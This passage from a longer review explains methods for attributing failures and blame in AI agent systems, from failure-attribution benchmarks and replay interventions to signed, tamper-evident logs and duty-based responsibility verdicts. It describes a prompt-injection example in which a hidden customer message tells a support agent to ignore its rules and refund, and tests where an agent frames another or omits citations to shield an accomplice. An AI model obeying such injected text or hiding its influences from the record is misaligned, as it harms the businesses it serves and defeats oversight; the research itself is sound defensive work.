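The York diagrams are more complete and much closer to how an investigator would describe the crash. They show that earlier omissions by Uber increased the burden on the driver, who risked becoming what Ryan and colleagues call a "liability sink", an operator who takes the blame for a system's failures. But the diagrams have no equations, so they cannot be used to calculate whether a better risk assessment would have saved Herzberg. The label "causal" reflects a judgement by the NTSB or the person drawing the diagram. Uber also appears as a single institution, because the sources name no individuals inside it.

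Because Ryan and colleagues drew the crash diagrams already knowing what had happened, they also tried the method on a tool still under development. The tool predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of complications such as a heart attack in the next six months. The records used to train it had more missing values for patients from deprived backgrounds, so its predictions for them might be worse. Many clinics had maintained the database over the years, and no single person was responsible for the gaps. Using the diagram, the team traced the problem from the incomplete records to the biased training data and on to the doctor who would see the prediction, and they added tasks to reduce the risk. The exercise can show, before anyone is hurt, that nobody is responsible for a task. Finding out whether assigning the extra tasks makes patients safer would require results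 from clinics that use the tool.

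## Experiments on finding the faulty step in AI agents' runs

Developers of an AI agent may have logs from thousands of failed runs, and they can often run the same task again. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different jobs take turns. Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a run to fail. Researchers have tested automatic methods for this since 2025, and the results depend heavily on what they count as the right answer.

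### The decisive error

Most of this work uses the definition of a decisive error from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the action at that step been replaced with a correct one and the earlier steps left unchanged. If there are several decisive errors, the goal is to find the earliest. This definition applies the but-for test to each step in turn.

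The definition is less clear about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Suppose an agent misspells a hotel's name at step 3, fixes the spelling at step 4 and books the wrong date at step 9. If someone corrects every step from step 3 onwards, the booking succeeds, so the harmless misspelling is the decisive error. If the agent continues by itself after the step 3 correction, it will probably still book the wrong date, and the decisive error is step 9. Methods that rerun the agent usually use the second interpretation.

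Some failures have no decisive error. If two steps each ruin the task, correcting only one does not help. This is overdetermination, as in the refused loan. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, have a decisive step that a replay can verify.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the collection of failed runs used to compare most later methods. It contains 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that were given real-world questions to answer. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question, and their logs are at most ten steps long. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average about 52 steps.

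Three experts divided the logs among themselves, read them and wrote down the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason. They marked 15–30% of their answers as uncertain, discussed these until they agreed, and then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The experts did not correct the steps and rerun the system, so each label is an informed opinion about what would have happened if they had.

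The language model GPT-4o was then tested on reproducing the labels. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time, the best result of any method, but the right step only 8.7% of the time, which is worse than random guessing (11.6%). The best result for the step was 14.2%, which GPT-4o reached by going through the log one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it identified, but this method found the right agent only 32% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy for the step was close to 0%.

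The methods did better on questions about many runs taken together. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. This would help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it would not help someone establish responsibility for a single failure.

### Results by 2026

Newer methods either have a language model read the log, have it turn the log into a graph before looking for the fault, or rerun the agent. *AgenTracer* (2025) used reruns to label more than 2,000 runs and trained a small language model on them. The trained model reads new logs without any reruns. CHIEF builds a graph (Wang, Wu and colleagues, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026), as does the method in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). FAMAS reruns the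 whole task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs.

| Method | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the whole log | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 reading the whole log | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| FAMAS, given the task's correct answer | 23.8% | 41.4% |

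Better language models account for much of the progress. With no special method, Opus 5 scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the short logs, and the graph added another 9 points. The leading methods differ by only a few logs. The 55.2% score is 69 logs out of 125, and the previous record of 51.6% was 65 out of 126. Bakish and colleagues treat a gap of up to four logs elsewhere in their results as sampling noise.

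On the long logs, FAMAS, which reruns the task, did best. It found the labelled step in 24 of the 58 logs, compared with 17 for each of the two graph methods. FAMAS had the advantage of being given the correct answer to the task, but CHIEF still found only 17 when it was given the answer too. FAMAS also used far more tokens, about 430,000 per long log compared with CHIEF's 55,000.

Bakish and colleagues also report that their method came within three steps of the labelled step in 84% of the short logs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a window of three steps either side can cover seven steps of a ten-step log. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, even the simple rule of always naming the first step is right for 15.9% of the short logs, which is better than GPT-4o did when it read each log whole.

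Some researchers have tried to find the faulty step from the internal activity of the language model that reads the log. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that the raw activity only weakly distinguishes the steps where failures began from other steps.

### Known and inferred dependencies

Engineers who run conventional cloud software face a similar problem. A large website may consist of hundreds of small programs, called services, that call one another over a network. To test a diagnostic tool, engineers can stop or slow down one service and check whether the tool finds it, so nobody has to judge what the cause was. Tracing software can give them a dependency graph by recording which service called which. Without such records, they have to infer the graph from monitoring data such as response times.

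Suppose a shop's checkout and recommendation pages both slow down because they share an overloaded database. A program that infers the causal graph from response times may draw an arrow between the two pages. The record of calls would show that both pages call the database and neither calls the other. A graph based on that record therefore rules out some possible causes, but it does not show which of the remaining services is at fault. It can also leave out real influences, such as two services competing for the same processor.

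Researchers have also begun to test agents by injecting faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark of 275 runs across five agent systems, with ten kinds of fault, such as slow tools, corrupted tool outputs and messages sent to the wrong agent. Each faulty run has a fault-free counterpart with the same input. Another benchmark, Who&When Pro, replays the start of a successful run, inserts one error and lets the run continue. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that this method has produced 12,326 labels. These labels are more objective than the experts' opinions in Who&When, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those agents make themselves.

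An agent system can record its calls to tools and other agents as easily as a website can, but the record does not show which text a language model drew on, so someone has to infer that part of the graph. Bakish and colleagues tested how much the recorded and inferred structure each help. They first grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, which requires no inference because the log records which agent took each step. Their full method also has a language model draw arrows between the groups, then follow them backwards from the failure while checking them against the log. The table shows how often each version found the faulty step in the short logs.

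| Model | Raw log | Steps grouped by agent | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 48.4% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.8% | 45.2% | 53.2% |

For the two weaker models, most of the gain came from structure already in the log, and the inferred arrows added less. Opus 5 improved less than those models, and most of its gain came from the inferred arrows and the guided reading. More structure does not always help. In its developers' tests of CHIEF, giving a model the graph without the rest of the method raised its accuracy on the long logs from 5% to 19% for the step but lowered it from 50% to 38% for the agent.

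### Which of the graphs are causal

An arrow in a causal graph is a claim about what would happen if someone changed the variable at its start. Most graphs in this field do not meet that standard, even if their names suggest they do.

In an Adaptive Influence Graph, the language model draws arrows in hindsight, and only where a later step reused earlier work in a way connected to the failure. A missing arrow therefore doesn't rule out a causal connection, whereas it would in a causal graph. CHIEF's graph is partly closer to a causal graph, because some of its arrows show which step's output became another step's input. Its other arrows, and its "counterfactual" checks, come from a language model's reading of the log. Both graphs organise the log so that a model can search it more easily, and the results above suggest that this is useful.

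In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the notation of interventions but accurately call their graph "causal-inspired". They ask a language model whether a later step would have happened without an earlier one, and whether the earlier step was enough to produce it. They draw an arrow between the steps only if the later step needed the earlier one and the earlier one was enough. In the refused-loan example, this test would give no arrow from the high-risk score to the refusal, because the fraud rule would have produced the refusal anyway.

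*DCFA* estimates the effect of correcting a step by replacing the run up to that step with a corrected version, keeping the original later steps, and having a model predict the outcome. In a real intervention, the later steps would respond to the correction. With the best of six models, the method still found the right step in 53% of the short logs, although it too used the task's correct answer.

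In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the arrows in their graph. They look for several errors in each run. Each node is a kind of error, such as a formatting error or a failure to keep track of context, so an arrow between two nodes is a general causal claim and not a finding about a single run. They begin with pairs in which the first error usually comes earlier and makes the second more common. They borrow this method from research on how cancers progress.

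They then test selected arrows by intervention. A language model repairs the first error in a recorded run, and the run continues with every tool result held at its recorded value. A second model judges whether the later error is still there. Holding the tool results fixed isolates the effect that passes through the agent's reasoning, but if the repaired agent searches for something new, it still receives the old search results. The measure also lacks a comparison with continuations without a repair, in which some of the later errors might have disappeared too.

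With the strongest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the graph raised the score for detecting kinds of error on one set of runs from 33.5 to 42.1 out of 100. The share of errors for which the model identified both the kind and the place rose only from 13.7% to 15.3%. Four of the five open-weight models scored highest on detection when the graph included untested correlations as well as the arrows that had passed the test. This is unsurprising, because a correlation between two errors can help to predict the second even if repairing the first would not prevent it. Hou and colleagues recommend using only the arrows that passed to decide what to repair.

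### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent's run as a structural causal model. At each step, the agent's context consists of its instructions, the available tools and the history so far. The language model samples an action from the probabilities it assigns in that context, and the tool returns a result, which becomes part of the next context. At the end, a scoring function scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The arrows in the causal graph come from how the program works, so nobody has to infer them from the log.

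The software offers five interventions at any step:

- *Redraw.* The same model chooses its action again from the same context.
- *Action.* The investigator replaces the action with a chosen one.
- *Observation.* The investigator replaces the result that the tool returned.
- *Context.* The investigator edits the history that the model reads.
- *Policy.* A different model takes over from that step.

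After each intervention, the agent continues on its own. Because its choices are partly random, the software repeats the continuation many times and reports how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval.

Shah's method uses redraws to locate the fault, but redraws have a problem. In his example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction telling the agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose the agent decides to give the refund in 60% of the runs where it sees such a message, and always carries out its decision.

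| Step redrawn | Bad outcomes after the redraw | Drop from the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 60% | 40 points |
| 2. Decide to refund | 60% | 40 points |
| 3. Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order had nothing to do with the failure, but redrawing that step has as large an effect as redrawing the decision, because every later step depends on the new history and the agent has to make its decision again. You therefore can't identify the cause from the size of the effect. Shah instead chooses the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, which is step 2 here. Shah calls this the point of commitment, because redrawing any later step no longer prevents the failure.

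This rule picks the latest step that matters, whereas the usual definition picks the earliest, so the two can disagree about the same run. The rule's answer can also change with the number of reruns, even for the same failure. Suppose that in 5% of runs the agent notices while writing the confirmation that it has broken the rules, and reverses the refund. With 20 reruns, the effect of step 4 would probably be indistinguishable from zero, so the rule would pick step 2. With 2,000 reruns, the effect would be clear, and the rule would pick step 4.

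Redrawing also cannot find a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent always obeyed the hidden instruction, redrawing the decision would always produce another refund, so redrawing would show no effect at any step. Replacing the decision with a refusal would show that it was a but-for cause, but the investigator would have to know the right action.

### Two steps that fail together

The point-of-commitment rule also identifies only one step, even when a failure needed two. Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the blame among the steps. A step joins the group of contributors when the software keeps its actual action instead of redrawing it.

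Shah tested this on an artificial run with a planted cause, in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. If the software redraws both, the outcome is bad with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Holding one step at its actual, wrong action raises the probability to 0.3, and holding both raises it to 1. Holding a step therefore adds 0.21 if it is the first one held and 0.7 if it is the second, for an average of 0.455.

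The software's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. The exact shares add up to 0.91 rather than 1 because there is a 0.09 chance that a fresh run would have failed anyway. Redrawing one step at a time gives effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.7 for the second. These add up to more than 0.91 because redrawing the first step also redraws the second.

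These tests show the arithmetic works when the right answer is known. Shah validated the method only on artificial models, and tools with real side effects, such as one that pays refunds, are outside its scope. Applying the Shapley value to real agents would also create some strange histories. For example, the software might redraw the order lookup but hold the refund at its actual value, so that the agent refunds an order it never looked up. The loan file whose income and debt ratio did not match had the same problem.

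### Why a replay may not repeat the run

A language model's temperature controls how random its choices are. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, but replaying a run on a hosted model often still gives different text. Shah gives two reasons. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it adds 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adds 100. The provider also processes many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests there are.

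The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and every later token then depends on a different text. Saving the random draw solves the problem for a model that the investigator controls, but it is not enough for a hosted model, because the model's probabilities can change too. Some providers also do not let customers set the temperature. Shah found that a local model did replay exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

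The agent's surroundings can also differ in a replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, with fixed rules instead of a language model choosing the actions. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored five copies from each point and compared what happened next with the original run. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

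The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, which determined when the tools would fail. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved this as well, every replay matched. A developer who compared the copies only with one another would have seen no differences and missed the problem. But the differences did not change the final result of any run, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether they would affect an agent that uses a language model.

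They propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should report how often an unaltered replay agrees with the original run. They found no such measurement in the rerun methods they reviewed, including *CausalFlow* and Causal Agent Replay. Shah's software can report how often a replay reproduces the agent's actions, but Shah gives no figure.

### Comparing a repair with a placebo

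Because agents act partly at random, a failed run may succeed when repeated without any correction. *CausalFlow* replaces suspect steps, reruns what follows and looks for the smallest change that turns failure into success. It found such repairs for 42.7% of failed runs in tests covering more than 3,000 problems in mathematics, programming, question answering and medical web browsing. Another method, DoVer, accepts a repair if the run succeeds in two out of three replays, according to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026). If a run has a 28% chance of succeeding without a repair, a useless repair would pass that test about one time in five.

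Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this with a placebo. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Thirteen language models each read the logs of 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps, and proposed a replacement for the agent's action at one step of each run. The software restored the office to its state before that step and checked that every tool result matched the recorded one. It then made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. The score is the success rate of these continuations minus the success rate of the placebo, which replays the agent's original action at the same step.

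Canale and Soulis chose failures that rarely recovered when the agent restarted from its first irreversible action, with an average success rate of 3.5%. But when they restarted the same runs from random steps without correcting anything, as a placebo, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, and the lowest-ranked model raised it by 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

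A successful repair is much better evidence of a causal effect than agreement with a label, and the two measures can rank models differently. GPT-6 Astra was eighth at repairing runs but came first when Canale and Soulis scored each model by how often it chose the step that most other models chose. But a successful repair doesn't always identify where the failure began. An agent that has misread a document may still succeed if something makes it read the document again much later.

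In one of their examples, an agent handling a refund request took 44 steps and failed to send the customer a complete email. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three in five continuations succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. Both changes helped, so the run had no single faulty step to label. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of the continuations succeeded, compared with three in five with the original refund.

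Individual diagnoses were also unstable. When GPT-6 Luna analysed the same 62 runs a second time, its average score barely changed, but it chose a different step in 26% of them. A developer comparing diagnostic models can average over these changes, but the choice of step may decide the outcome for a person whose work or product is blamed for one failure. Anyone using a diagnosis to assign such blame should at least repeat it and test its proposed repair against a placebo.

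## Experiments with signed records and declared duties

The replay methods in the previous section assume the log is accurate and look for the step that made the difference. That is enough for a developer who wants to fix an agent. If a warehouse robot injures someone, however, the robot's maker, the software vendor, the warehouse operator and their insurers all have money at stake, and any of them can object that somebody changed the log afterwards. Even if they all accept the log, the agent whose command caused the injury may have done exactly what its operator required, so identifying the cause doesn't establish who is to blame. Researchers in computer security worked on both problems long before AI agents were common.

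### Records that reveal tampering

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, and nobody has a practical way to find different data with the same code. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. A Merkle tree makes such checks faster. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, is left. The log's keeper can then prove that an entry is in a log of 10,000 by supplying only 14 other hashes.

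*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers a log kept by an untrusted party. The keeper must be able to prove to auditors that a given event is still in the log and that the log is consistent with what they saw earlier.

An intact record can still contain false statements. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The system it describes is for networks of computers whose owners do not trust one another. Each computer signs its messages and logs what it sends and receives. Any other computer can request the log and replay it with a reference program, which defines correct behaviour. A mismatch proves a fault, and a computer that behaved correctly can always refute a false accusation. Some faults show only when two parties compare records. If a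 server with ten units of storage promises eight to one client and five to another, neither client can detect the fault from its own messages.

PeerReview requires computers that always respond to the same messages in the same way. It is poorly suited even to deterministic learned components, because nobody has a reference program that gives the right answers. A bank could use a copy of its scorer as the reference, but the copy would repeat every bad score, so the replay would match the log and reveal no fault.

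### Breaking a rule and causing harm

Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, take an example from the film *Flight*. A pilot breaks the rules by drinking and taking cocaine before a flight, but does not cause the plane's dive. The plane dives because the maintenance staff had failed to replace a part.

Datta and colleagues' main example is an attack on a login system. Before sending her password to a server, a user asks three notaries whether the encryption key she received belongs to that server. She accepts the key if at least two of them confirm it. An attacker substitutes his own key, all three notaries falsely confirm it, and he gets into her account. Two false confirmations would have been enough, so they find three separate causes, each containing a different pair of notaries together with the attacker, the user and the server. The user is part of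 every cause even though she followed every rule. The server departed from its program, but only in an unrelated exchange, so they call it a "harmless deviant".

Some parties can also break the rules unseen, for example by passing a secret to an accomplice. In *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) therefore look for the smallest groups of rule-breakers whose misconduct would have been enough for the violation. This can clear someone who took part. Suppose a doctor improperly opens a patient's file with the approval of the chief of medicine, but could also have opened it alone. The doctor's misconduct would have been enough, so the chief is not held responsible. Künnemann and colleagues can prevent this by considering only alternatives in which the trusted parts of the system run much as they actually did. They used automated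 proof tools on several real protocols and proposed two repairs to Accountable Algorithms, Kroll's protocol for computations by public authorities.

All of this work relies on a protocol that specifies what each party should do. No protocol can cover everything a language model might be asked, but an operator can still declare some definite duties.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

*AUDITA*, by Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen, describes software that combines tamper-evident records, declared duties and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. It works in six steps:

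1. *Record.* Each agent signs every message it sends to another agent. The message lists the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it is meant to have. At regular intervals the software seals the messages in a Merkle tree, and all the interested parties keep the root.
2. *Select.* The investigator defines the harmful outcome as a condition that is either true or false, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. The software follows the citations back from that outcome and keeps only messages whose signatures and seals are valid.
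3. *Gate.* It drops every command whose effect never reached the outcome.
4. *Grade.* It calculates each agent's degree of responsibility from the remaining messages.
5. *Replay.* It removes the suspected messages, reruns the event, and reports a cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin.
6. *Verdict.* For each agent it reports the duties that applied, any breach, the degree of responsibility, and the harm.

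The gate deals with preemption. Suppose two programs each send a command that is enough to make a vehicle hit a worker, but a safety lock keeps the second command from taking effect. The messages look the same with or without the lock, but the recorded state of the vehicles shows that only the first command took effect, so its sender has degree 1 and the other sender has degree 0. Without the lock, each would have degree 1/2. In the accident models described earlier, a person had to decide which failure preempted which, whereas here it can be read from the record.

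The last step follows the four legal elements of negligence. An agent is culpable only if it both breached a duty and was a cause of the harm. Suppose a sensor detects a person entering a robot's path, and a supervising program has a duty to stop the robot within a set time. It sends no stop command, and the robot injures the person. The movement command and the missing stop command are both but-for causes with degree 1, but only the supervising program is culpable, because the program that ordered the movement breached no duty.

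The model includes a missing action as a variable only if somebody had a duty to take it. In the refused loan example, this rule distinguishes the reviewer, whose job was to check the file, from the branch manager, who could have overridden the decision but had no duty to. The degree of responsibility could not distinguish between them.

### Tests on working agents

Du and Chen first tested the software on language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner sets up the task, three solvers work on it, an aggregator combines their answers by a declared rule, and a verifier checks the result. The researchers injected faults and analysed 145 failures from three sets of runs.

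They compared each method's degrees of responsibility with the true ones. The error is 0 for an exact match and 1 for a completely wrong answer. Naming only one of two equally responsible agents gives an error of 0.5.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Correcting one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita without the duties | 0.408 |
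| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without access to them | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, or 95%, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. (*AUDITA* gives a range of 95% to 98% for the three sets, but its count for one of them is 43 out of 47, or 91%.) The pipeline's design probably explains much of this high share. For example, if the aggregator's rule is to take the majority answer, one solver's mistake can reach the final answer only if the aggregator breaks the rule. But many real systems have such checks too. In 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role let the decisive error pass, and the experts attributed the failure to a different agent.

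The comparison favors Audita more than it appears to. A method that is allowed to name only one agent cannot score better than 0.5 when two agents are equally responsible, so the answer format accounts for much of the language model's 0.589. The language model was also an older one, Qwen2.5-72B from 2024, and newer models are far better at finding faulty steps.

A more basic problem is that Du and Chen calculated the true answers with the same formula that Audita uses, and counted only agents that had breached a duty. When they removed the duties from Audita, its error rose to 0.408, well above that of Shapley values, which also ignore duties. With a smaller model in the pipeline, Shapley values had an error of 0.041, compared with 0.111 for the full method.

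### Simulated accidents

CulpaBench, the second test, contains more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility with several robots. Du and Chen based most of its causal patterns on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those accidents was overdetermined, so they took the pattern for overdetermination from legal and philosophical writing.

Audita's error was 0 on all five main patterns. The language-model judges had an average error between 0.30 and 0.34, depending on how they read the log, and Shapley values averaged 0.45. The true answers came from a separately written program that reran the simulated world without the suspected commands. But that program used the same definition of responsibility as Audita, so a perfect score shows that Audita calculates responsibility correctly under that definition, not that an engineer or a court would divide it the same way.

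Some results depend less on the formula. In 300 accidents, an outside event caused the harm and no agent was responsible. The language-model judges named a culprit in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita never named one, but this was easy because no agent's message led to the outcome, so the judges' failure is the more interesting result. In another 74 incidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because a supervisor had not issued a required stop command. When the list of candidates did not include the supervisor, the judges blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs.

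Du and Chen also used the verdicts to choose which single fault to repair. Repairs chosen this way prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as repairing a fault at random. Comparing them with repairs chosen by an engineer or a current language model would be a harder test.

The verdicts depend heavily on the declared duties. When the researchers kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If the warehouse operator writes the list of duties, it can largely decide in advance whether a vendor's agent will be found culpable. The parties should therefore agree on the list before anything goes wrong, and whoever issues a verdict should always state which standard they used.

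### Forged records and engineered blame

Du and Chen attacked the records in several ways. Forged messages did not affect the verdict, because they failed the signature check. In an unsigned copy of the same log, the forgeries made an innocent agent look responsible in all 450 trials.

Deletion is harder to handle, because a seal can show that a message is missing but cannot restore it. Audita then reports a range covering every possibility that fits the surviving evidence. If two commands were each enough to cause a collision and someone deletes one, the other sender's degree becomes "between 1/2 and 1". In the tests, the range always contained the true value. A cautious user can take the lower end, as in the Blackstone rule described earlier.

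Signatures cannot stop an insider from making another agent causally involved in a harm. For example, a malicious agent can send a harmful command only if it has received a routine message from the agent it wants to frame, which makes the victim's message a genuine but-for cause of the harm. In 600 simulated incidents, this attack and a subtler one always raised the victim's degree of responsibility to 1. But Audita never found the victim culpable, because that requires a breach in the victim's own signed messages or a failure to send a required one. It could also identify the attacker by replaying the event with a standard declared in advance in place of the attacker's behaviour. The researchers designed these attacks from their own theorems, so the tests confirm that the software behaves as they proved it should, and other attacks may exist.

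### Honest mistakes

One of the theorems shows that wherever honest mistakes can happen, no auditing standard based only on the messages a solver sent and received can both clear all dutiful conduct and catch every harmful error. Suppose a solver follows all its duties and reasons consistently, but still reaches a wrong answer that causes harm. An auditor who clears the solver misses a harmful error, while one who condemns it condemns dutiful conduct.

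This follows almost directly from the definitions, but Du and Chen add a more useful result about records in which a solver gives a well-argued answer that might be right or wrong. A standard that clears all dutiful conduct and identifies every harmful error would have to fault the solver exactly when the answer is wrong, so applying it would amount to checking the answer.

The practical effect therefore depends on how easily answers can be checked. If checking is easy, as with a program that comes with tests, the operator can make passing the check a duty, and an agent that skips it is in breach. For a credit scorer, nobody can check at the time whether the applicant would have repaid. An auditor with the complete record could establish that the scorer was a cause of a mistaken refusal and still find no breach. The bank may have been at fault for using a scorer that makes too many such mistakes,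 but the auditor can judge that only against a duty that applies to the bank.

### Influence that nobody cited

The record contains only what the agents sent through it. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents to other channels, 15.7% of the responsibility no longer appeared in the record. As a result, some agents received too little responsibility, but none received too much.

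The record itself can also have gaps. The software rejects a command that cites nothing, but it cannot verify that a language model has cited everything that influenced the command. If a planner reads two messages, acts on both and cites only one, the uncited message has no path to the outcome, so the gate drops it. The replay step cannot correct this because it tests only causes that have passed the gate. The causal graph therefore depends on what the agents report, and an agent could protect an accomplice by leaving out a citation. An investigator could guard against this by also removing uncited messages from the agent's input and checking whether its command changes.

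Like Causal Agent Replay, Audita can do exact reruns only on models that the operator controls, so it gives a confidence interval for hosted models. Computing time roughly doubles with each additional message that might be part of a cause. An analysis took about 0.9 seconds with 8 such messages and 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 20 messages would take more than an hour and 30 about seven weeks. All the physical accidents were simulated, and Audita has not yet been tried on real robots or commercial systems.

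The method loses its advantage on the static logs of Who&When, which cannot be rerun. A reduced version that only reads the log found the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41–51% for the same language model used as a judge. The formal definition of responsibility helps little without the signed records and the replays.

### A causal graph published in advance

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, apply tamper-evident records to single decisions such as loans. A bank accused of discriminating by gender can claim afterwards that its model was responding to education or debt instead. Kareem and Çeliktaş therefore propose that the bank publish a causal graph before it uses the model, and label each path from gender to the decision as allowed or forbidden. For every decision, the bank would then sign a packet containing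 the inputs, the result, an estimate of what each path contributed, and the hash of the published graph.

The Causal Harm Rate measures discrimination as the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender changed only along the forbidden paths. The test used 10,000 invented applicants whose characteristics roughly match summary statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. In one version, the model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women, but the Causal Harm Rate was 0 because gender affected the decision only through debt and credit score, which were allowed paths in the graph. Adding direct discrimination raised the rate to 0.43.

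They then left the arrow from gender to the decision out of the graph, and the measured rate fell to 0.012, even though the discrimination remained. Adding an unnecessary arrow hardly changed the result, which was 0.445. A bank could therefore hide discrimination by publishing a graph that omits an important arrow. Publishing the graph early stops the bank from changing its account later and gives outsiders a specific claim to challenge, but the signature only proves that the bank made the claim. An independent test of the scorer, like Mazhar and Galhotra's, would be a useful check.

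Kareem and Çeliktaş also report a rate of 0.386 for a version in which the model discriminates by gender indirectly, through age. In their published equations, however, gender has no effect on age, so the path they meant to measure does not exist. They also assume that whoever signs the packets is honest, but if the bank enters a false income, the seal will preserve it.

For the refused loan, such a packet would show which version of the scorer ran, what income it received and what it returned. It would not contain the scorer itself, so the bank would still need a runnable copy to find f(0).

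### Requirements for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five things that an auditor must be able to establish about an AI agent's actions. The two systems above meet them to different degrees:

| An auditor must establish | Audita | Causal Evidentiary Governance |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Signed messages between agents | Inputs and result of each decision |
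| In what context, including retries and approvals | Whatever passed through the record | Versions of the model, policy and graph |
| Whether it complied with policy | Declared duties | Forbidden causal paths |
| Who was responsible | A degree and any breach for each agent | Not covered |
| Whether the evidence is intact | Signatures and seals, with copies held by several parties | Signatures and seals, with an honest signer assumed |

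A policy check can find that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record is insufficient to tell. Suppose a company requires human approval before any payment, but its log has no field for approvals. Nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, no matter how many payments it records. Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field can make a whole class of policies undecidable, so a company should write down its policies before it designs the log.

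They also rank the protection of records in four levels, from lowest to highest: none, logs that only allow additions, logs linked by hashes, and signed records that an outsider can verify. The highest level can add little delay. They tested a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and keeps a signed record of it. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, whereas a language model typically takes seconds to respond. The program blocked all 48 attacks prepared for the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it recorded only part of the chain of agents that had delegated the task, and an investigator would need the whole chain to trace a harmful call to its origin.

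Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish a short "Auditability Card" for each agent system, with one question for each of the five requirements and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. Their evidence comes from separate tests of their own tools, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

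## Experiments inside the learned component

The audits and replays described so far treat a credit scorer or a language model as a closed box. Rerunning the model cannot show whether the refused applicant's score depended on her ability to afford the repayments or on the mismatch between her recorded income and her occupation. Researchers try to answer such questions by intervening inside the network.

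Nothing in a neural network is hidden from people who hold a copy of it. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations before it and a set of fixed numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy can read every weight and activation, and can set any activation to a chosen value during a run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a structural causal model:

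H₁ = f₁(X)

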